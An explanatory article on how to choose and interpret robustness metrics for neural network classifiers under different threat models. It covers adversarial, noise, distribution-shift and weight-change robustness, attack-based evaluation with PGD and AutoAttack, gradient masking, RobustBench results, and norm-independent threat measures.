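# Choosing robustness metrics for neural networks according to the threat model

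## What a threat model specifies and why one model has several robustnesses

Robustness is the degree to which a trained model keeps giving correct outputs when something changes. The changes that worry people have little in common. For example, an attacker may edit an image pixel by pixel, a sensor may add noise, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or an engineer may round a network's stored numbers to fit it onto a phone. Much of the research began with edited images. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) recounts how Szegedy and co-workers took images that a leading classifier labelled correctly, changed the pixels slightly, and got different labels, typically with no difference a person could see. Inputs that an attacker designs to cause a mistake are called adversarial examples.

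A network can withstand one kind of change and fail badly under another. A robustness score is therefore meaningful only relative to a threat model, which specifies what may change, by how much, and whether the change comes from an adversary, chance or circumstance.

### Classifiers, losses and norms

A classifier is a function that assigns one of several labels to a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. A neural network classifier passes these numbers through layers of simple operations to compute a score for each label, then outputs the label with the highest score. With two labels, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the label. The weights are numbers inside those operations that training adjusts to lower the loss, which is a number that grows as the output on a labelled example gets worse. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each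 input number or each weight. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs, from the same source as the training data, that the model classifies correctly.

A norm measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input number, ℓ2 is the straight-line length of the change, and ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes. ℓ0 (not strictly a norm) is the count of numbers that changed. The perturbation size, ε, is the largest change the threat model allows, measured in the norm that model specifies.

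### The parts of a threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes an adversary by its goals, capabilities and knowledge. The paper calls for specifying these because, without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. For the same reason, claims of robustness to noise or shifting data, which involve no attacker, also need to specify the conditions they cover.

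An attacker may change the input, the data source or the weights. Carlini and colleagues mention an attacker who flips bits in the stored weights, which a defence against small input changes is not designed to prevent. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates poisoning attacks, which corrupt the data or the model during training, from evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a finished model. Robustness metrics for a finished network concern changes made after training. Protection against these changes need not protect against tampering with the training data, or vice versa. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training on adversarial examples may make a classifier more robust around each input without detecting a backdoor in the training set, while statistical methods that remove outliers from the training set do not certify the finished classifier's behaviour near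 an input.

A threat model also specifies the allowed set of changes. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) define this set in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* with a function that scores how threatening a change is and a threshold ε. The usual function is a norm, and they show its weakness by altering a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, all with the same ℓ∞ size, 240/255 of the brightness range. After noise, motion blur or a change of saturation, the picture still showed a rose hip. The fourth change turned it into a picture of something else, so a classifier that kept the label "rose hip" over the whole allowed set would mislabel that picture.

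Gilmer and colleagues also object to small-norm rules, because real attackers seldom need to be imperceptible. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a border. They instead grade attackers by how freely the attacker can choose the input, from changes that no human could detect, through changes that preserve the content, to any input at all. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but reply that a model that fails under small-norm changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. That seems right when the realistic attacker can also make the small changes, but someone who can only put stickers on a road sign may not be able to.

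A threat model specifies who or what chooses the change to an input, as well as how large the change can be. An adversary fits the change to the particular input and often to the particular model. Random changes are fitted to neither, and a change in circumstances, such as a new camera, tends to affect every image in much the same way. An adversary also has a goal, which may be any wrong label or one specific error. A malware author, for example, wants malicious programs to be classified as benign but gains nothing from the reverse. Gilmer and colleagues also consider who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect samples of its output and retrain on them. Most defence research assumes the harder case for the defender, in which the attacker moves after the defender has fixed the model.

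The adversary's knowledge ranges from everything about the model, including its weights (a white-box attack), to only the answers to a limited number of queries (one form of black-box attack). *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" attacker with no direct access to the model, and counts computational effort as part of the attacker's capability. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker fully knows the defence. Cryptographers have long worked this way, following Kerckhoffs' principle that a system may rely on secret keys but not on a secret method.

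Last, a threat model specifies how to combine the results into a number. This can be the worst outcome over the allowed changes, the average outcome, or the average within the worst-performing group of inputs. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) also recommend that the evaluator state a tolerance, the largest loss of performance acceptable for the application. The tolerance is smaller for a clinical decision tool than for a spam filter.

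Two scores that differ in any of these parts are hard to compare. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, makes this point about attack success rates. The rates for a planted backdoor and a printed patch are both percentages, but they measure different risks. The first is how often the backdoor steers a system to the attacker's target, and the second is how often the patch degrades the system's performance.

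### One template for five kinds of robustness

All of these fit one expression:

robustness loss = aggregate, over the allowed changes c, of the loss after change c

L(w; x, y) is the loss of a network with weights w on input x with true label y. Each familiar kind of robustness comes from choosing what c acts on and how to aggregate.

| Kind of robustness | Loss under the threat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generalisation | mean over new (x, y) from the training source of L(w; x, y) |
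| Adversarial | mean over (x, y) of the maximum, over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(w; x + δ, y) |
| Random noise | mean over (x, y) of the mean, over random δ, of L(w; x + δ, y) |
| Distribution shift | mean over (x, y) from a new source of L(w; x, y), or the maximum of that mean over several sources or groups |
| Weight changes | maximum or mean, over ‖v‖ ≤ r, of the mean over (x, y) of L(w + v; x, y) |

In ordinary generalisation, only the draw of examples changes. If L counts errors, one minus the adversarial entry is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation.

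The order of the maximum and the mean matters. In the adversarial row, the maximum is inside the mean, so the attacker picks a separate δ for each input. In the rows for shift and weights, the maximum is outside the mean, so all inputs share one change. The mean of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the mean over the same set of changes, so an adversary who tailors the change to each input does at least as much damage as any shared change from that set.

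Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, use a similar template for training methods. They start from a reference distribution of data, define a set of distributions within some radius of it, and choose a pessimistic or optimistic rule for resolving the uncertainty. If the reference distribution is the observed data and the radius is zero, the result is ordinary training. In their experiments on images and on reward models, which predict human preferences, the best method varied with the task, the validation data and the metric they wanted to improve.

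Other metrics fall between the mean and the maximum. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) defines the probability that noise leaves the classification of a given input unchanged. If the noise covers the allowed set, adversarial robustness depends only on whether that probability is below one. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) replaces the maximum with a quantile, so a small share of the worst changes no longer determines the score.

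### A classifier with 100 inputs

Suppose a linear classifier has 100 inputs, each with weight 0.1, and predicts the label from the sign of the weighted sum. For one correctly classified point, the sum is 0.5. An adversary may move each input by 0.06. Decreasing every input by that amount lowers the sum by 100 × 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.6, to −0.1, which flips the label.

If each input instead receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, most of the noise cancels out. The score then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.06 × √100 = 0.06, so the prediction flips only if the score moves by more than eight standard deviations. For Gaussian noise, the probability of this is about 4 in 10¹⁷. Random noise is much less likely than the adversary to flip the prediction even when the individual changes are the same size. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by exactly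 0.06, which is within the adversary's limits, the prediction flips only if at least 92 of the 100 tosses go the wrong way.

If a shift to a new sensor makes every reading 0.06 too low, it changes the inputs exactly as the adversary did. If half the readings are 0.06 too high and half are 0.06 too low, the score stays at 0.5.

Another difference appears when we measure accuracy. Suppose half the test points have a positive label and a score of 0.5, and the other half have a negative label and a score of −0.5.

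| Change to the inputs | Effect on the point with score 0.5 | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | stays at 0.5 | 100% |
| Adversary, up to 0.06 per input | falls to −0.1 | 0% |
| Independent noise, standard deviation 0.06 | 0.5, give or take 0.06 | almost exactly 100% |
| Shift, every input down by 0.06 | falls to −0.1 | 50% |
| Shift, half up and half down by 0.06 | stays at 0.5 | 100% |

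The uniform shift causes the positive points to be misclassified and pushes the negative points further onto their correct side. The adversary reverses the direction of the shift for the negative points, so they are misclassified too.

The threat model's norm can change which of two models is more robust. Consider a second classifier that also has a score of 0.5 but differs from this one in putting a weight of 1 on a single input and 0 on the other 99. If an adversary can change every input a little, the single-input classifier is ten times as robust, because reaching its decision boundary (the line between labels) takes a change of 0.5, while reaching the first classifier's takes only 0.05 per input. If the adversary can change only one input, but by any amount, the first classifier is more robust, because it takes a change of 5 to reach its boundary and still only 0.5 to reach the single-input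 classifier's. Under Gaussian noise of equal strength on every input, the two are equally robust.

Two points can respond identically to input changes but differently to weight changes, because the effect of a weight change depends on the inputs. For example, if all 100 inputs equal 0.05, the score is 0.5, and moving every weight by 0.06 in the worst direction lowers it by 0.3, which doesn't change the label. If 50 inputs equal 1 and 50 equal −0.9, the score is also 0.5, but weight changes of the same size can lower it by 5.7, which changes the label.

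### How far real classifiers follow the arithmetic

The example follows Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an adversary's effect on a linear score grows in proportion to the number of inputs. They trained a logistic regression model, which is linear, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after an attack with ε = 0.25, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

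Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for linear classifiers in general, the random noise a classifier can withstand is larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor that grows as √d, where d is the number of inputs. (In the example, √100 = 10 is the ratio of 0.6 to 0.06.) They also tested a linear classifier with 7% test error on handwritten 4s and 5s. The smallest change that altered the label had an average ℓ2 length of 0.08, while random changes could reach an average length of 0.97 before more than 1% of them altered the label. That is longer than the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit, which was 0.72.

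Clean accuracy does not determine robustness either. Fawzi and colleagues built a toy task from tiny images of vertical or horizontal lines, with one class slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier using total brightness and a quadratic classifier using line direction both labeled every image correctly. For four-pixel images with the brightness difference in their illustration, the smallest change that caused an error was 0.1 for the linear classifier and about 0.71 for the quadratic one.

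Training a neural network on random noise does little to protect it against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two versions of a small network on digits with random noise added, and they misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples. A similar network trained without noise misclassified 89.4%. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Deep networks show the same gap between random and adversarial changes as linear classifiers, but perhaps for a different reason. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, report that the decision boundary lies far from a typical input in most random directions and very near in a few particular ones. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to networks behaving almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found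 the reverse, with networks markedly less linear along attack directions than along random ones. The 100-input example is therefore a sound illustration of how the threats differ, but not a reliable explanation of how deep networks behave. Noise with mean zero doesn't shift a linear classifier's output on average, but it can shift a nonlinear one's. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) identifies this average shift in a model's output as a major source of the harm that random input changes do.

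### Direct measurements and proxies

Direct metrics apply the changes that the threat model allows, or bound their effect, and count the errors. A proxy is some other quantity that researchers hope will predict those errors. The 100-input classifier has a perfect proxy. Its absolute weights add up to 10, and dividing the score of 0.5 by 10 gives 0.05, the exact ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary, with no attack needed. Nobody has such a simple formula for deep networks, so experiments have to test whether a sum of weights predicts anything about them.

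The same metric can measure robustness to one threat directly and be a proxy for robustness to another. Sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly, directly measures robustness to weight changes, but it is a proxy when used to forecast accuracy on new data. Accuracy under added noise directly measures robustness to a noisy sensor, but it is a proxy for robustness to an adversary. It would have been almost perfect for the 100-input classifier, whose robustness to an adversary was zero. Ben Braiek and Khomh sensibly recommend artificial distortions as stand-ins for shifts that nobody can foresee, but the resulting accuracy is then a proxy for performance in the field. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that accuracy itself lacks a theoretical justification as a measure of robustness to shifted data. Still, if a user is concerned about wrong labels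 under a particular shift, accuracy on data from that shift measures this directly.

Average performance is easier to measure directly than worst-case performance. Carlini and colleagues observe that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but that no comparable shortcut exists for a worst case. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An evaluator therefore has to search for the worst case, and may miss it. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) separates whether damaging changes exist within a given budget from whether a particular procedure can reach them. When an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the attack may have missed a damaging change that exists.

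## Measuring accuracy under attack

To measure robustness to an adversary, evaluators usually attack the model and calculate its robust accuracy, the fraction of test inputs it still classifies correctly. They choose a norm and a perturbation size ε, then search for an adversarial example within ε of each test input. An input counts as a failure if they find even one, or if the model misclassifies it before any change, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

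Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. Its standard threat model sets ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every value by up to 8. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the standard limit is 4/255. An attack is a method of searching the allowed changes. Nobody can check them all, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 17 choices for each (from −8 to +8), which gives 17³⁰⁷² combinations.

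### Projected gradient descent

The most popular white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), according to Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Despite its name, it climbs, looking for the allowed image with the highest loss. Under the ℓ∞ norm it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
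2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step η in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of each gradient entry matters, so all the values move by the same amount.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. If a value is now more than ε from where it began, return it to the limit, and keep it within the valid range of brightness.
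5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with P for the projection, each round computes

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

The 100-input classifier from the previous section has weights of 0.1 and a score of 0.5. The attack lowers the score by lowering every input. With η = 0.02, each round lowers the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2, so the score goes from 0.5 to 0.3, then 0.1, then −0.1. The label flips in the third round, when every input has moved by the full 0.06. A fourth round would bring each input's total change to 0.08, and the projection would reduce it to 0.06.

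Deep networks are harder to search because the gradient changes from point to point. The attack can get stuck at a local peak in the loss where the label is still correct. Croce and Hein found that the loss typically stops rising after a few rounds, so the number of rounds is a poor guide to an attack's strength. They attributed this plateau to the fixed step size. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. They compared it with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models.

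### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A successful attack settles the matter for that image, because anyone can feed the altered image to the model and see the wrong label. A failed attack doesn't, so the images that survive include all the robust ones and possibly some fragile ones:

true robust accuracy ≤ share surviving every attack tried ≤ share surviving any one of them

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and adding another attack can only lower it. The bound can be too loose to be useful. Croce and Hein attacked a model by Pang and co-workers that classified 93.52% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 89.48%, but Auto-PGD with a different loss reduced it to 0.00% at the same ε.

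That model was an extreme case of a common problem. Croce and Hein attacked 49 defended models from recent papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. (In the exception they came within 0.03 points of a figure that the original team had needed 180 restarts of PGD to reach.)

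Comparisons between models are also unreliable when accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If model A scores 60% and model B scores 55% under the same attack, B may still be more robust, because the attack may work badly on A. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so when the two bounds are close, robust accuracy is known almost exactly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists one model with 32.24% provable robust accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, which leaves a range of only 0.4 percentage points. However, the model's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

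### Gradient masking

Attacks that follow gradients fail when the gradients are uninformative, even if there are many damaging inputs. This is called gradient masking, and one cause is rounding. A network turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. Suppose the correct label has a score of 200 and the only other label has a score of 0. The wrong label's probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that most networks use, so the computer stores it as 0 and the correct label's probability as 1. Every term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is multiplied by either the wrong label's probability or one minus the correct label's, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't find a direction to move the input. Dividing both scores by 100 leaves all the model's predicted labels the same, but lowers the correct label's probability to 0.88, so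 the gradient is no longer rounded to zero.

Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and co-workers, whose gradients vanished for almost every colour value. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the clean 81.30%. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective. They also designed a loss that ignores scale, the difference of logits ratio (logits are the raw scores):

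DLR = −(correct label's score − best wrong label's score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct label scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5. A version of Auto-PGD with this loss cut the accuracy of the Atzmon model to 41.16%.

Gradient masking has causes other than inflated scores. A defence may include an operation with no useful derivative, or it may add randomness, so that the attacker computes the gradient for a different random draw from the one used to classify the image. Masking can also be unintentional. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, describes two findings from 2025. Li and co-workers showed that TRADES, a well-established method of robust training, masks gradients under certain settings. Kassis and co-workers studied diffusion-based purification,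 in which an image generator cleans the input before classification, and found that its apparent robustness collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough random draws.

### AutoAttack's four components

Because one attack can fail so badly, Croce and Hein combined four attacks in a package called AutoAttack, which has no settings for the evaluator to tune. It counts an image as a failure if any of the four finds an adversarial example.

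| Component | How it searches | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Climbs the usual training loss and adjusts its own step size | A badly chosen step size |
| Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss | Aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn | Gradients that vanish because the scores are large, and searches that head for an unpromising label |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary | Failures peculiar to maximising a loss within a fixed ε |
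| Square Attack | Makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries, without gradients | Misleading gradients |

The DLR component was the most dependable. The gap between its robust accuracy and the lowest result from any component on the same model was always less than 12 points. The largest gaps for the other components were 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

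A model by Xiao and co-workers shows why a mixture of attacks matters. It keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its gradients erratic. Its clean accuracy was 79.28%, and FAB left it unchanged. The two versions of Auto-PGD reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks succeeded on partly different images, so together they reduced accuracy to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% reported in the original paper.

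### Attackers who can only send queries

Square Attack also represents a different adversary. The other three components need the model's weights to compute gradients, whereas Square Attack needs only the scores the model returns for each image. This makes it considerably weaker against well-behaved models. The adversarially trained network of Madry and co-workers, one of the best-known defences, kept 53.10% accuracy under Square Attack and 44.04% under the full AutoAttack. For an ImageNet model, the figures were 46.8% and 27.6%.

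Even under a threat model in which attackers can't obtain the weights, the higher figure, 53.10%, is also an upper bound. It is the accuracy after 5,000 queries by one particular method. An attacker may lower it further with more queries or a better method, or by attacking a similar model whose weights are public and trying the resulting images on the target. An evaluator who wants to rely on the secrecy of the weights should therefore state the number of queries and whether the attacker has a similar model, and should test both the query attack and the transferred images.

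Comparing the two kinds of attack also checks whether the gradient attacks are working. A white-box attacker can do anything a query-only attacker can, so if Square Attack beats the gradient attacks, as it did on the model by Xiao and co-workers, the gradient attacks have failed.

### Adapted attacks and the state of RobustBench

AutoAttack runs the same four searches on every model. A defence may withstand all four without being robust, especially if its designers used AutoAttack to develop it. To build an adaptive attack, the evaluator studies how the defence works, identifies what would make a standard attack fail, and changes the attack accordingly. Against Yang and co-workers' defence, which has a random component, for example, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient computations at each step, and robust accuracy fell from the reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

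RobustBench publishes both an AutoAttack figure and the best known figure, which is the lowest that anyone has established. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 several models have lost ground this way:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | How the lower figure arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal values | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with a smooth stand-in for the added operation when computing gradients |
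| Stable Neural ODE, which adds a block designed to settle into stable states | 71.28% | 64.20% | Adversarial examples made on the underlying model and transferred |
| k-winners-take-all (the model by Xiao and co-workers) | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD |

The Neural ODE model adds a block to a network whose best known robust accuracy is 66.56%. The block therefore raised the AutoAttack figure by almost five points but left the full model, if anything, slightly less robust than the original network. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack, which moves it from first place to second.

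The maintainers of RobustBench regard AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. Adaptive evaluation takes a lot of time and nobody can standardise it, so they rely mostly on AutoAttack and restrict the models they accept. For instance, they exclude models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop to make a prediction, because such features often obstruct gradient attacks without making the model much more robust. These restrictions are sensible for a leaderboard, but someone who wants to deploy an excluded kind of defence, or one with an unusual component, still needs an attack adapted to it.

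The newest entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard date from 2024. The top model has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, and its training data included 300 million synthetic images. The 2018 network of Madry and co-workers has 44.04% robust accuracy. An ordinary network with no defence has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy has risen greatly since 2018, but even the top model fails on at least a quarter of the test images under changes that people can barely see.

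Improving robust accuracy also lowers clean accuracy, and the loss is hard to judge without knowing what an undefended model would have scored. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 RobustBench models with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture. On average, the defended models were 7.6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images for the ℓ∞ threat, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. Only 90 of the comparisons used exactly the same architecture, and among those the average gap in the four groups of models ranged from 4 to 14 points. Bunzel also lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%, although the leaderboard's best known figure for it is 73.10%. The higher figure is an upper bound, and it is easy to repeat such bounds from earlier papers as if they were measurements.

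### From one perturbation size to the whole curve

Robust accuracy at 8/255 gives no information about what happens at 4/255 or 12/255. An evaluator could repeat the attack at many values of ε, but there is a more direct way. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and so returns a distance for each image instead of a success or failure. If d(x) is the distance that it finds for image x, and the test set has n images, the robustness-perturbation curve is

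ρ(ε) = (number of test images with d(x) > ε) / n

An image x that the model already misclassifies has d(x) = 0, so the curve starts at clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. An attack may miss the smallest damaging change but cannot find a smaller one, so d(x) is never below the true distance, and the whole curve is an upper bound on the true accuracy under attack.

Two models' curves can cross if their distances are distributed differently across images. Suppose model A has a distance of 5 on each of four images, while model B has distances of 1, 1, 9 and 9. At ε = 4, A gets all four right and B gets two. At ε = 6, A gets none right and B still gets two. Which model is more robust therefore depends on ε.

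Scionis, Melis and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. For Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, the starting point is AttackBench, an earlier benchmark that ranks attacks by comparing them with a pool. For every image, it takes the smallest distance that any attack in the pool has found. The curve from these distances is the attack frontier, the tightest estimate the pool can give. AttackBench then scores each attack with an Attack Optimality Index:

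AOI = (R − area under the attack's curve) / (R − area under the frontier)

R is clean accuracy multiplied by the ε at which the frontier reaches zero. This is the area that would remain under the accuracy curve if an attack found no adversarial examples, so the index is the attack's reduction in area as a share of the frontier's reduction. An index of 100% means that the attack matches the frontier, but the frontier may still overstate the network's robustness if every attack in the pool missed the same adversarial example.

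Since different attacks succeed on different images, Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. They used 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. A greedy procedure repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the average index most per query. These "queries" include backward passes, which need the network's weights, so they differ from a black-box attacker's queries. They chose the ensembles on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13.

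With 12,000 queries per image, the ensembles equalled or beat AutoAttack's index on all 13 held-out defences under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. At the standard perturbation sizes, they gave an equal or lower robust accuracy on all 13 defences under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ1, but on only five under ℓ∞, where AutoAttack's figures were 0.2 points lower on average. AutoAttack therefore remains at least as good a test under ℓ∞, the most common threat model, at the standard perturbation size. The new ensembles also contain only white-box gradient attacks, with no counterpart to Square Attack, so they can overestimate the robustness of a model that masks its gradients.

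The models' rankings depended heavily on the perturbation size, ε. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten values of ε, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. Some of this movement is expected because the ranking follows clean accuracy near ε = 0, and at very large ε the attack succeeds on almost every image, so a handful of images can decide the order. But some reversals are substantial, including one between two models discussed below.

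The curves can also help save computation. Scionis and colleagues suggest first attacking a new model with the ensemble that needs the least computation, at 4,000 queries. If the new model's curve already lies below that of an established model tested with 12,000, they would reject it, since more queries can only lower its curve further. This reasoning is sound for the new model, but the established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger or better-adapted attack could bring it below the new one. The shortcut is safest when the established model has already withstood attacks designed specifically for it.

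### What an index without ε leaves out

To rank defences without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues define a defence frontier. For each image it takes the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves, as if one could pick the best model separately for every image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a model is

DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier

The area under a robustness-perturbation curve equals the average distance d(x), because an image with a distance of 5 adds 1/n to the height of the curve from 0 to 5. The DOI is therefore the model's average distance divided by the frontier's. Models A and B above both have an average distance of 5. If the images are in the same order for both, the frontier's distances are 5, 5, 9 and 9, which average 7, so both models have a DOI of 5/7, or 71%. The index ranks them equally, although at ε = 4 one model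 classifies every image correctly and the other only half.

Real models can also rank differently by DOI than by robust accuracy at a fixed ε. Maini and co-workers trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, and Wang and co-workers trained one against ℓ∞ attacks alone. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Maini network has a slightly higher DOI, at 60.4% against 59.5%. But at ε = 0.5, the standard ℓ2 limit, its robust accuracy is 58.9% and the Wang network's is 70.3%, so choosing by DOI would give much lower accuracy against an attacker with that budget. Under ℓ∞, the model with the highest DOI, from Gowal and co-workers, scores 87.7%, and the next model scores 83.8%. At ε = 8/255, however, the Gowal model has 66.7% robust accuracy and the other has 67.9%.

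In both cases a model scores higher on the index for resisting changes that the attacker can't make. When the attacker's budget is known, robust accuracy at that budget is the relevant measure, and the nearby part of the curve shows how much an error in the estimated budget matters. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the application. The DOI is more useful when the budget is unknown, or for a first comparison of many defences. Its absolute value depends on the pool of models, since a new model that raises the frontier lowers the existing models' scores without changing their order.

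### Choosing the norm

An index over all ε still covers only one norm, and results vary far more between norms than between values of ε. The Gowal model ranks first of 20 under ℓ∞, 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. With the 12,000-query ensembles, its robust accuracy is 66.7% at the standard ℓ∞ limit but 7.8% at the standard ℓ1 limit of 12, which allows large changes to a few colour values. A model that Zhong and co-workers trained against ℓ0 attacks ranks first under ℓ0 but has 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 under ℓ∞. Training against several norms at once doesn't guarantee good results on all of them. The Maini network, which was trained this way, ranks second under ℓ0 and third under ℓ1 but 15th under ℓ∞.

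If a real attacker can make any of these changes, an image should count as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. This test can be very severe. Talluri cites an experiment in which Dai and co-workers tried nine kinds of attack, at 20 strengths, on 16 models. Under the most damaging attack, accuracy was lower than random guessing would give.

Another defect of all the norms is that an ℓp ball, the set of changes up to size ε, has the same shape around every image, regardless of its content. As the rose hip example showed, a large ball can include a change that turns the picture into something else. Shrinking the ball to exclude such changes also excludes harmless ones of the same size, such as blur or noise.

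Muthukumar and colleagues respond with a measure they call Projected Displacement (PD), which depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. Around an image x, they treat the direction towards any training image of another class as unsafe. They then measure how far a change δ goes in each unsafe direction u, relative to half the distance to the corresponding training image x̃, and take the largest value:

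PD threat of δ = maximum over u of [ max(δ · u, 0) / (½ ‖x̃ − x‖₂) ]

Suppose the only training image of another class is 10 units to the right of x. A change of 4 units to the right has a threat of 4/5 = 0.8, and a change of 6 units has a threat of 1.2. A change of 20 units to the left, or straight up, has a threat of zero. With a limit of 1, the attacker can move x up to halfway towards the other image, and any distance in directions with zero threat.

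Muthukumar and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier is also perfectly robust up to a PD threat of 1, in an idealised version where the true label of every possible image is known. No such guarantee holds for an ℓp ball large enough to contain images of another class. For ImageNet, they approximated the unsafe directions with 50 training images from each class. They applied 30 kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise and fog, to 5,000 images at five levels of severity. Many of these distortions were as large in the ℓ∞ norm as the difference between two photographs of different things, so no ℓ∞ limit could include the distortions and exclude changes of class. A PD limit could separate most of the distortions from changes of class. DreamSim, a neural network that predicts human judgements of similarity, could also do this, but it must be trained on such judgements, and distance measures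 of its kind are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

The approximation can underestimate threat. In the simplified example, a change of 20 units straight up has zero threat only because no sampled training image of another class lies in that direction. If that change crosses the true boundary between classes, PD assigns zero threat to a change of label. The factor of ½ and the 50 images per class worked in these experiments, but they don't follow from the theory. PD can also overestimate threat. In one of the paper's own examples, a distortion that affected only the background had a threat of 1.4, well over the limit. Counting only the pixels that belong to the object can correct this, but the threat model then depends on how well another program outlines the object.

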